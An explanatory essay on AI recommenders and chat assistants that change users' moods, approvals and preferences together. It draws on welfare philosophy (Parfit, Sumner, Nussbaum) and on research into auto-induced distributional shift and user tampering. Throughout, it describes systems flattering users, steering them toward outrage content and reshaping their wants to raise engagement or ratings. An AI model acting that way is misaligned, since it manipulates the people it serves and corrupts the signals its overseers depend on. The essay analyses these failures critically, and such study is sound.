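# AI systems that shift a person's moods, approvals and stated preferences together

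## What value signals are, and when their agreement is evidence

A value signal is anything observable that people take as evidence of what is good for a person, such as a smile, a five-star rating, a return visit or a remark like "I'd like more of this." Nobody can measure a person's good directly, so companies that run recommender systems (software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees) or make chat assistants such as ChatGPT rely on value signals instead. They use them to judge whether a system serves its users, and to train the system or choose which version to release.

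That double use is a problem because mood, ratings, habits and wishes all come from one person, and a system that the person uses every evening may change who that person is. If it does, every signal can rise while the person is no better off, or is worse off. Agreement among several signals is ordinarily good evidence of a benefit, but it is hard to know when this has stopped being true.

### Five signals and how each misleads

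*Momentary mood* is how a person feels while using a system or just afterwards. *Approval* is a favourable judgement of one reply or item, such as a thumbs-up. *Engagement* is behaviour such as clicks, time spent and return visits. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want when asked. *Later endorsement* is the person's judgement, looking back after a month or ten years, that something was worth having.

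Engagement is plentiful and easy to misread. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that a user may reply to a post out of anger, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. A change to a ranking system can also affect engagement differently in the short and long term. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that removed some quality checks from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

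Approval is more deliberate, but a "like" on a picture of a celebrity at an awards show doesn't show whether the user likes the celebrity, the show or the dress. Platform staff also told Cunningham and colleagues that they struggle to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that thumbs-up data is often useful but can favour agreeable replies.

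A person's stated preferences depend on how the question is asked and on what happens if they don't answer. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two ways of offering users the choice to hide "like" counts. When users had to switch the feature on, 0.72% hid the counts. When it was on by default, 35% left them hidden. Either figure could be mistaken for what users want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues further that preferences, however well recorded, fail to capture the full content of human values.

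Mood is the most immediate signal and the noisiest. A bad night's sleep lowers it whatever the system does, and people choose sad films on purpose. Answers to broader questions about well-being are steadier, but hardly anything changes them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, so finding no change is weak evidence of no effect. When people give later endorsement, they know how things turned out, but they have also lived with the system in the meantime, and their endorsement comes too late to train most systems on.

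### Why designers combine them

Because the signals have different faults, the obvious remedy is to use several at once. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) notes that most earlier studies of user satisfaction combine engagement with feedback that platforms request. Surveys are more precise than behavioural data, but they produce less of it. Platforms commonly survey a small random sample of users, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions in ranking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that these predictions are only proxies, which a platform has to keep checking against real answers.

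Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the remedy in use at full scale. Meta asked random viewers how well a video matched their interests. Its older rules for guessing interest from behaviour had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as true interests actually were. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, and Meta began to give videos with high predicted interest a modest boost. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and more users kept coming back.

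Chat companies combine different signals too. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI puts less weight on time spent and clicks than on whether users leave having done what they came for and whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

The case for counting agreement as evidence rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the odds that a system benefits a person start out even, and each of three signals comes out positive 80% of the time when the system does benefit the person and 20% of the time when it doesn't. One positive signal is then four times as likely if there is a benefit (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4), so it multiplies the odds of benefit by four. Three positive signals multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, making them 64 to 1. Three signals that are each wrong 20% of the time have together raised the probability of benefit from 50% to 64/65, or about 98%.

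The multiplication is valid only if the signals' errors are independent. Once we know whether the system benefits the person, learning that one signal is mistaken must not change how likely we think the others are to be mistaken. Philosophers who study agreement among witnesses also require independence. In the model in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, no source's report depends on what the others report.

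Real signals fall somewhat short of this even when nobody's tastes have changed. Meta's interest model takes the main ranking system's predictions as inputs, so the two share some errors. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its survey question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the agreement between the answers and those measures lends the measures less support.

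Researchers also read agreement as a sign that a measure is sound. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a survey question about how likely viewers were to return for more posts of the same kind. They took the answers' correlation with those to two other survey questions (r = 0.63 and 0.58) as evidence that the question was valid, and the answers' small overlap with clicks and likes as evidence that it added information. Both inferences are standard, and they are reasonable in a population that the system has not influenced.

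### The same arithmetic when the system can change the person

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the system has changed the person so that every signal is positive, whether or not the person benefits. We call this tampering, and assume for now that it is equally likely in either case.

Three positive signals can arise honestly or through tampering. If the system benefits the person, three honest positives have probability 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.4608, and tampering adds 0.1, for a total of 0.5608. If the system does not benefit the person, three honest positives have probability 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072, and tampering again adds 0.1, for a total of 0.1072. The odds of benefit are therefore 0.5608 to 0.1072, or about 5.2 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

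With ten signals, even a good system is unlikely to get unanimity without shifting the signals together, because 0.8¹⁰ is only about 0.107. The total probability of unanimity is 0.9 × 0.107 + 0.1 = 0.197 with a benefit and almost exactly 0.1 without one. That gives odds of just under 2 to 1 in favor of a benefit, or 66%.

| Signals, all positive | Chance of benefit, no tampering possible | Chance of benefit, 10% risk of tampering | Chance that tampering has occurred |
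|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 18% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 30% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 66% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 52% | 95% |

The chance of benefit peaks at three agreeing positive signals, then falls back towards the even odds it started from as more are added. Ten untampered signals, each right 80% of the time, should include some disagreement, so when all ten agree, tampering is the likelier explanation. Under these assumptions tampering never leaves a negative signal, so a single negative would rule it out, and nine positives out of ten would put the chance of benefit above 99.99%. If a tampered signal could instead come out negative one time in twenty, nine positives out of ten would give a 90% chance of benefit, and ten out of ten would give 72%.

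*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the same effect for police line-ups. In its model, witnesses at a fair line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, they pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty.

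Two of the assumptions matter a lot. The first is that whether a person has been tampered with is independent of whether they benefit. If instead every tampered person fails to benefit, confidence that the person benefits is 69% after three positive signals and only 33% after ten. (Philosophers dispute whether a person can be better off for having been changed in this way.) The second assumption is that a tampered signal carries no information. Gunn and colleagues show that if the corrupted results still depend a little on the truth, confidence falls at first and then rises again as results accumulate. So more signals can help, provided the extra ones still respond to how the person is doing.

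### Three ways to raise every signal

A person might ask a chat assistant for help with job applications. The assistant may improve the letters, and the person gets interviews. Or it may praise weak letters, and the person feels good, rates the replies highly and keeps coming back because they wrongly believe the letters are good. Or, over weeks of warm conversation, it may lead the person to care more about the conversation than about the job. A dashboard of mood, approval, engagement and stated preference could look the same in all three cases.

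When a system misinforms a person, they may later learn the facts, and their endorsement then drops. But if the system has changed what the person feels and wants, later endorsement can stay high, because the person judges the result by their new wants and isn't disappointed. A change in the person is therefore harder to detect than a lie, and waiting longer before asking may not help.

Honesty doesn't prevent this either. *How to solve deception and still fail* argues that true statements in the right order can persuade people of too many things, and that a process which selects plans for human approval can make that approval diverge from other evidence of what people value, including their future approval. The essay attributes this to the selection itself, so no one has to intend it. The problem is therefore wider than manipulation in the usual sense. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*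 (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, but a system could change its users without hiding anything. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual version "preference laundering", in which the system appears to serve the user's wishes while shaping them towards its own ends.

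People's wants change constantly, often for the better. A friend who keeps taking a reluctant person to the opera until they love it has done them no wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and objects to large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially when they leave the person worse off. To measure how much of a shift the system caused, one needs a baseline of how the person's preferences would have changed without the system.

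Meta's results are encouraging, and better matching is the simplest explanation for them. But ratings and return visits would also rise if the recommendations had narrowed what viewers find interesting, and we cannot tell from those numbers alone which explanation is right.

### Fixed biases and growing shifts

Signals can also go wrong together for reasons unrelated to the system. Someone who slept badly may feel low, rate the app harshly, close it early and say they don't want to use it. These signals agree, but they are all misleading. This kind of error averages out over days and users, and a randomized experiment removes it because bad nights are about as common in each group.

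Neither method removes a shift that the system causes, because the shift occurs only in the group that uses the system and can move many users in the same direction. In an experiment, such a shift is a real treatment effect.

Some fixed biases persist and can be impossible to detect from behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who tries options, gets good or bad outcomes and misperceives some of them at a constant rate. If the user registers 90% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones as good, an option that is good half the time seems good 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). An unbiased user would behave identically if the option were good 60% of the time, and the paper proves that no amount of observation can distinguish the two cases. An observer can, however, detect confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user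 already believes, by arranging a run of failures. The unbiased user gives up the option, while the biased one continues. Whether passive observation could also reveal confirmation bias remains unknown.

A system's influence differs from all of these because it can grow. An optimizer is a system, or the training process behind it, that selects behaviour because it scores well on a measure. If changing the person raises the score, more optimization will tend to find more ways of doing it. In the worked example, the risk of tampering would then rise above 10% while the dashboard improved. At a 30% risk, the same three positives give a 68% chance of benefit, and at 50% they give a 60% chance.

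There is some direct evidence that AI systems' ability to change people is growing, but it covers only persuasion, which is one way of doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and others in which training a model on whether users were convinced made it more persuasive. It also cautions that evidence on the size of future effects is limited.

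### Reward, policy and horizon

Much of the worry concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Reward is a number, which might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click in a recommender, or a prediction of how a user would rate the reply in a chat assistant. A policy is the rule the trained system uses to pick its next action. The horizon is how many future steps of reward count when training compares policies. A myopic system has a horizon of one step.

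How far ahead a recommender optimises can determine whether it favours changing the user. For example, a recommender might choose between gardening posts, which users always click 60% of the time, and outrage posts, which they click 50% of the time at first and 90% of the time after seeing one. A myopic recommender, which maximises only the next click, shows gardening, since 0.6 beats 0.5. Over three steps, gardening yields 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 expected clicks and outrage yields 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3. A recommender that maximises clicks over all three steps therefore shows outrage and changes the user, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

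Shortening the system's horizon protects less than it appears to. In a conversation, influencing the user can bring approval within seconds, as when flattery lifts the user's mood and a thumbs-up follows. The company's process for choosing software may also have a longer horizon than the software itself. Firms routinely run A/B tests, in which they show two versions to random groups of users and keep the one with the better results. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms decide on launches after experiments of one or two weeks and set team goals measured against comparison groups over six to twelve months. A ranking formula that optimizes only for the next click can therefore have been chosen for its effects over a year. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes this argument about chat assistants, assuming that their makers mainly track retention, which is likely but unconfirmed.

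### The two conditions for the failure

The failure requires that the system can affect the person and that doing so raises its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this with a diagram in which arrows of cause and effect connect a decision, the score and the variables between them. The diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score. In the paper's example, a recommender's choice of posts influences the user's opinions, which influence clicks. This completes the path, so the recommender may have an incentive to control those opinions. It might, for instance, show posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

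The test for an actual incentive is a thought experiment in which the posts on the screen stay the same, but the user has the opinions that a different selection of posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks under every best-scoring policy, then influencing opinions is a means of getting clicks. The diagram alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and drawing it requires knowing which variables affect which.

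Breaking either the link from system to user or the link from user to reward removes the recommender's incentive to shift the user's opinions. The first link is hard to break, since a recommender that affected nobody would be useless. Everitt and colleagues propose breaking the second by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Shifting the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward. The model has to predict the original user's clicks without absorbing the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

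Even then, the recommender might change people by accident. The definition leaves out side effects, and a policy can shift opinions that don't affect its score. These shifts may be harmful, but training doesn't reward the policy for making them larger.

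## Parfit's addictive drug

The calculation about agreeing signals assumes that a person either benefits or doesn't, whatever the signals show. Philosophers disagree about what the benefit consists of, and they usually sort their answers into three kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Hedonists think a life goes well for someone to the extent that it is pleasant. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

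Hedonists see good mood as close to being the benefit itself, and desire theorists see satisfied preferences the same way. Both therefore have trouble explaining what has gone wrong when something changes a person and their mood and satisfaction rise. The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised this kind of problem for desire theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*.

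### Adding up desires

In Parfit's thought experiment, someone injects Ruth with an addictive drug. She then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if she didn't satisfy it within an hour. This never happens, because she has a free supply of the drug for life. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she spends the rest of each day as she did before.

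Parfit aims the case at what he calls Summative theories. These assign a positive number to every fulfilled desire and a negative number to every unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and add them up. Ruth doesn't want to be an addict and always regrets having become one, but the regret is mild, since the main inconvenience is remembering to carry her supplies. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the regret subtracts 2 a day, each day adds 8 to her total, and forty years add nearly 117,000. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the craving outweighs the regret. Summative theories therefore imply that whoever injected Ruth did her a large favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

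Parfit shows that we can't fix this problem by ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would rather not have that desire. If we ignore that desire, we have to conclude that great pain isn't bad for them.

Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of a life considered as a whole. Ruth would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted she would prefer to stop. Her morning cravings do not count, because she has already taken them into account in forming these global preferences. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also presents global desires as a way to limit which desires count.

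Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts both Parfit's solution and the case itself. Ruth can also consider a single injection as a whole, so it is unclear why her desire for it isn't global. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. Ruth strongly wants the injection and still wants it while she is aware of getting it, so by Parfit's own account she enjoys it. In that case the drug resembles a daily coffee that never runs out, and the word "addiction" is misleading because it suggests harm. Heathwood compares her regret to the unease that someone with a severe religious upbringing can feel about an innocent pleasure.

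This is a good objection to the original case. It also shows how much Parfit's verdict depends on a single preference, Ruth's wish to be free of the drug.

### A drug that Ruth is glad of

Suppose the drug also makes Ruth cheerful over a few months, and leads her to approve of her new life and to prefer it, taken as a whole, to the old one. Her mood, approval and global preference now agree. Parfit's verdict relied on her preferring to be free of the drug whichever way her life went, and she no longer has that preference.

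Two of the three signals may be nearly the same. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction always give the same verdicts as Parfit's global desire theory, and may be identical to it. If so, asking Ruth how satisfied she is with her life is nearly the same as asking whether she prefers it overall.

On a hedonist view, the enriched drug is good for Ruth. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), L. W. Sumner describes hedonism about welfare as the view that a life goes well for someone if and only if they experience it as agreeable or satisfying. The classical hedonists took pleasure to be purely a state of mind, so on their view its source makes no difference.

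The usual reply to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine gives its user any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do and are. But Ruth, unlike the novelist in the tank, has no false belief about what is going on. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* draws the same contrast between the machine and a pill that replaces a man's attachments. The pill leaves him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, and his beliefs are accurate throughout. Someone who rejects hedonism only because the machine deceives people has no objection yet to the pill or to Ruth's drug.

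Desire theorists have to decide whether to go by Ruth's desires before the drug or after it. Parfit's own rule for comparing alternatives favours the drug. He looks at the preferences the person would have in each alternative. Someone who stays at home to read *King Lear* may be glad they did, but might also have been glad to go to a party instead. If one evening would leave them very glad and the other only mildly glad, the first is better. By that rule, the drug is good for Ruth if she is very glad of her new life and would have been only mildly glad of the old one.

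Heathwood accepts this result in a similar case. A billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them, along with a pill that will gradually make them want all of it and stop missing what they left. The new life would fulfil far more of the desires they would then have. Heathwood thinks it would be the better life, but says he would refuse the offer. He sees no contradiction, because he doubts that refusing what is best for oneself is always irrational. That position is consistent, but he leaves open what would make the refusal rational.

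One could instead judge both lives by the desires the person actually has. Then the verdict changes with the choice. If they refuse the pill, the new life would have been worse, and if they swallow it, the new life is better. Fixing a date avoids this. Judged by what Ruth wanted on the day before the first injection, the drug is bad for her and stays bad. But a fixed date also rules out ordinary discoveries. Heathwood describes someone with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine who would love it if they did. By their earlier tastes, they do better to stick with the usual dull dinner. The same standard would hold a woman of fifty to what she wanted at fifteen. (Anyone who writes a formal objective for a system whose users' preferences change has to make this choice too.)

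Full information doesn't help either. Parfit quotes an idea that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered, that a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences. This deals with desires that rest on mistakes, but Ruth isn't making one. She can learn the drug's chemistry, who injected her and why, and still prefer her life. The earlier Ruth, knowing just as much, may still refuse the drug. They want different things, so more facts needn't make them agree.

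### Authentic happiness and objective lists

In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), Sumner identified welfare with authentic happiness, which must be both informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates the information requirement with a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife cheated on him, that his children and neighbours faked their regard for him and that his partner was embezzling. The autonomy requirement addresses cases such as a hopeless beggar who reports being satisfied because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered his standards. Sumner says that such people have never had a chance to form their own values, even though they don't lack information.

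Ruth knows the facts, so she meets the information requirement, but she fails the autonomy requirement if someone injected her without asking. In that case, Sumner can say that she is happy but that her happiness doesn't count as welfare.

Petersen points out that Sumner doesn't fully work out what autonomy is. If Ruth had asked for the drug, she might well satisfy the autonomy condition. Petersen also describes a man who points a toy gun at someone's head, counts to ten and walks away. The victim is terrified because of a false belief, so Sumner's theory implies that they had no negative welfare during those ten seconds, which is hard to accept. The autonomy condition faces the same objection, because if coercion had made Ruth miserable, her misery wouldn't count. Sumner could apply his conditions to happiness only, but he would then need a reason for treating misery differently.

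It is also unclear who gets to judge. When the businessman learns the truth, he may decide that his life was a farce or that it was great anyway, and Sumner thinks that is up to him. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. If Ruth has the same freedom to judge in retrospect, the drug determines her verdict, because she is drugged when she looks back.

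On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for Ruth however she feels about them. Parfit's examples of bad things include being manipulated, being deceived and losing liberty or dignity, so something bad has happened to her. How bad it is depends on the rest of her life. She has lost little if she keeps her work, her friends and her curiosity, and may even have gained if pleasure is on the list, but she has lost a great deal if cheerfulness has replaced them. An observer can check these things without asking how she feels, which is an advantage when all her attitudes have shifted together.

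Parfit ends his appendix with a composite theory, without committing himself to it. On this view, what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love, rational activity and similar goods while strongly wanting them, and pleasure in many other things has no value. I think this view fits Ruth's case best. It explains why her cheerfulness seems worth something if she now enjoys her friends more, and very little if she enjoys only the injections. But it requires someone to say which things are worth enjoying.

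### Wants that adjust to what is available

Even without a drug, people come to want what they have. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox thinks he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and asks why we should judge whether an arrangement is just by how well it satisfies people's wants if it has already shaped those wants.

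Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes a real case from a survey that the economist Amartya Sen uses. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Of the widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows, even though widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition.

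Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from desires that someone else deliberately induces, so strictly speaking Ruth's desire isn't an adaptive preference. He also distinguishes them from character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their limits, and which he thinks is fine. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster fails to establish this second distinction. If adaptive preferences are suspect because they form unconsciously, then ordinary hunger is suspect too. If a preference is sound whenever it fits what a person wants to want, then nothing is wrong with the preferences of a wife who was brought up to be obedient and suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes.

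Colburn's own test is for covert influence, which undermines autonomy when a person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he saw why he thought so. Luc Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) proposes a different test, whether the person ends up with coherent preferences, as they do after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox fails both tests. But a thorough enough change doesn't have to be hidden from the person and leaves their preferences coherent, so Ruth could pass both. She may know exactly why she likes her life, and her preferences fit together very well.

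Nussbaum thinks Elster's suspicion of adaptation is too sweeping. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. She argues that adaptation is bad when people stop wanting things they have a right to, and that we need an account of central human goods to identify those things. She supports her own account partly with the experience of women who have learned to read, or to stand up to domestic violence, and don't want to go back.

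But Ruth doesn't want to go back either. Nussbaum recognizes this problem, and concedes that any political scheme might seem able to justify itself by the desires it has formed. She replies that some desires, such as those for food, health, security and the use of reason, are fairly permanent, and that culture can blunt but not remove them. She therefore trusts desire "a little bit", as support for a list she defends on other grounds. This answer is reasonable when custom or law shapes desires, but it depends on how malleable people are. A drug that could alter even the fairly permanent desires would weaken it.

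### Is it paternalistic to discount them?

Anyone who sets aside a contented person's preferences may be accused of paternalism. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* observes that theories of well-being sometimes deal with adaptation by setting stricter conditions for which desires count, and that this adds to the worry that they will encourage policies that override what people actually want.

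Nussbaum answers that governments should guarantee opportunities and leave people free not to use them. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed making it compulsory for all Pakistani women. For Ruth, this would mean offering a safe and painless way off the drug and letting her turn it down.

Serene Khader puts more weight on conversation. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, form in conditions that don't favour it, and that people might be persuaded to change after scrutiny and exposure to better conditions. She warns outsiders against mistaking a forced trade-off for a preference. For example, a woman who risks HIV by not insisting on safe sex may be protecting her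 income and physical security. Khader argues that outsiders should work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives, so that the help is much less of an imposition.

Khader admits that people who really don't prefer flourishing are a hard case for her view. Ruth may be an even harder one, because if the drug makes her approval unshakeable, nobody could expect to persuade her, and her preference no longer meets the third part of Khader's definition. The definition therefore applies less to people who have been changed more completely.

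I think the charge of paternalism confuses how well off Ruth is with what anyone may do about it. We can believe that the drug has harmed her and still leave her alone. And by the time anyone makes the charge, whoever injected her has already overridden her preferences once.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. Such systems should neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change, as freezing everyone's present tastes would.

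Ammann illustrates the difference with people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Both end up loving the same music, so Ammann compares how far each person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. A third person watches jazz videos that a recommender keeps supplying and is obsessed after a few weeks. Ammann counts this case as mixed because nobody forced the viewer, but the viewer never set out to love jazz, and commercial incentives shaped the recommendations.

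Acquired tastes pass this test easily. So does most therapy, since patients usually seek it for reasons they already have and can stop. An antidepressant may change someone's outlook chemically, as Ruth's drug does, but a patient who asked for it and can come off it has steered the change, so the chemistry isn't what makes Ruth's case troubling.

Education is much harder to fit in, and it gives a sceptic the strongest objection. Schooling is compulsory, begins before a child can consent, lasts for years and rewards approved attitudes. By Ammann's criteria it may do worse than the jazz videos. Its defenders can say that good schooling leaves people better able to question what they were taught. But this justifies the process by its result, and someone has to judge that result to be good. Nussbaum argues more generally that any procedure we could accept for sorting preferences would contain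 so many values that it would become a theory of the good.

The sceptic can also argue that the values the first man used to steer himself towards jazz came from parents, friends and luck, which he didn't control. Either an unchosen origin discredits every value, or it discredits none and Ruth's new values are as much her own as anyone's. On this view, we call a change legitimate only because we are used to the influences that caused it.

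The first half of this argument seems right to me. Any line between legitimate and illegitimate change depends on a judgement that the ability to reconsider is worth having, and Ammann's line has drawbacks even for people who share that judgement. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved. Ammann accepts this consequence and treats the account as provisional.

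The second half proves less. Nobody chooses their first values, but adults have settled views and some practice in revising them. A change in their values can either go through those views and that practice or bypass them. A small child has few settled views to bypass, whereas Ruth had a clear view about the drug and someone bypassed it. This difference is one of degree, but it doesn't depend on what we're used to.

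The enriched drug still poses a problem for Ammann's second criterion. Suppose Ruth could painlessly give up the injections on any morning, but the drug ensures that she never wants to. Only the preference it gave her keeps her from stopping. Her staying on the drug is then poor evidence that she is free to stop, and asking her again next year wouldn't help. Better evidence would have to come from how the preference arose, or from what she says after some time without the drug.

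## A simulated news recommender that polarizes its users

Someone chose to inject Ruth with the drug, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media could change people's preferences without anyone choosing that it should. The algorithms that select posts typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. They can do this by showing people what they like, but Russell thinks it works better to change people so that their clicks become more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum from April 2021, quotes the passage.

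The questioner found this a bold claim and wanted to know what supported it. Russell has kept making it. In his later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls social media algorithms perhaps the clearest example of why people should shape technology and not the other way round. In a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, he said that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can move someone's beliefs and preferences a long way.

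A recommender could fill a feed with extreme posts for two reasons. The posts may get more clicks immediately, in which case even a myopic recommender will show them, and any change in the user is a side effect. Or they may get more clicks only once the user has changed, as with the outrage posts that beat gardening over three steps. Russell's argument depends on the second reason, which we can recognize because the recommender gives up clicks now to get more later.

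### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) generalize this worry in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They define an auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be beneficial, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used in snow, its data also shift, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

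Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of incentives that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Influencing users raises the score only later, so myopic training should hide the incentive to do so.

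Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, and under ordinary myopic training the agents almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained on the current round alone, yet in large populations the agents often cooperated. The copying step favoured learners whose earlier moves had set them up for a good score, and the worry is that A/B tests could do the same.

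Cooperation did not require extra selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five with a horizon of one step and no copying. An agent that mostly repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after having cooperated, when scores are high, so it attributes the benefit of the previous move to the present one.

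Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a simulated user's interest in that topic, and users who got articles they liked came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and users' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the whole audience was typically a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused less drift with population-based training than without it, so testing a weak system could be falsely reassuring.

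The paper stresses that the shift was built into the simulation. The experiment shows that changing the training method can enlarge it. A remedy that moved learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, worked in the small games but not on the news site. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later used a different objective in the same simulation, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

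### Alice, Bob and a hidden variable

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021, revised 2023) studied a recommender that earns reward for clicks, whereas Krueger's had a score for accuracy, and that plans many steps ahead. They use a causal influence diagram of the kind Everitt and colleagues developed in *Agent Incentives*, repeated over a series of time steps.

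Their first diagram contains only what the recommender can observe. The recommender uses a record of recent recommendations and clicks to choose the next article. This choice leads to a new record, and comparing the two records shows whether the user clicked on the article, which determines the reward.

A thought experiment shows that the record of what users have seen and clicked can't fully explain what they click next. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, so their records are identical. But Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore add a hidden variable for each user's preferences, opinions and interests.

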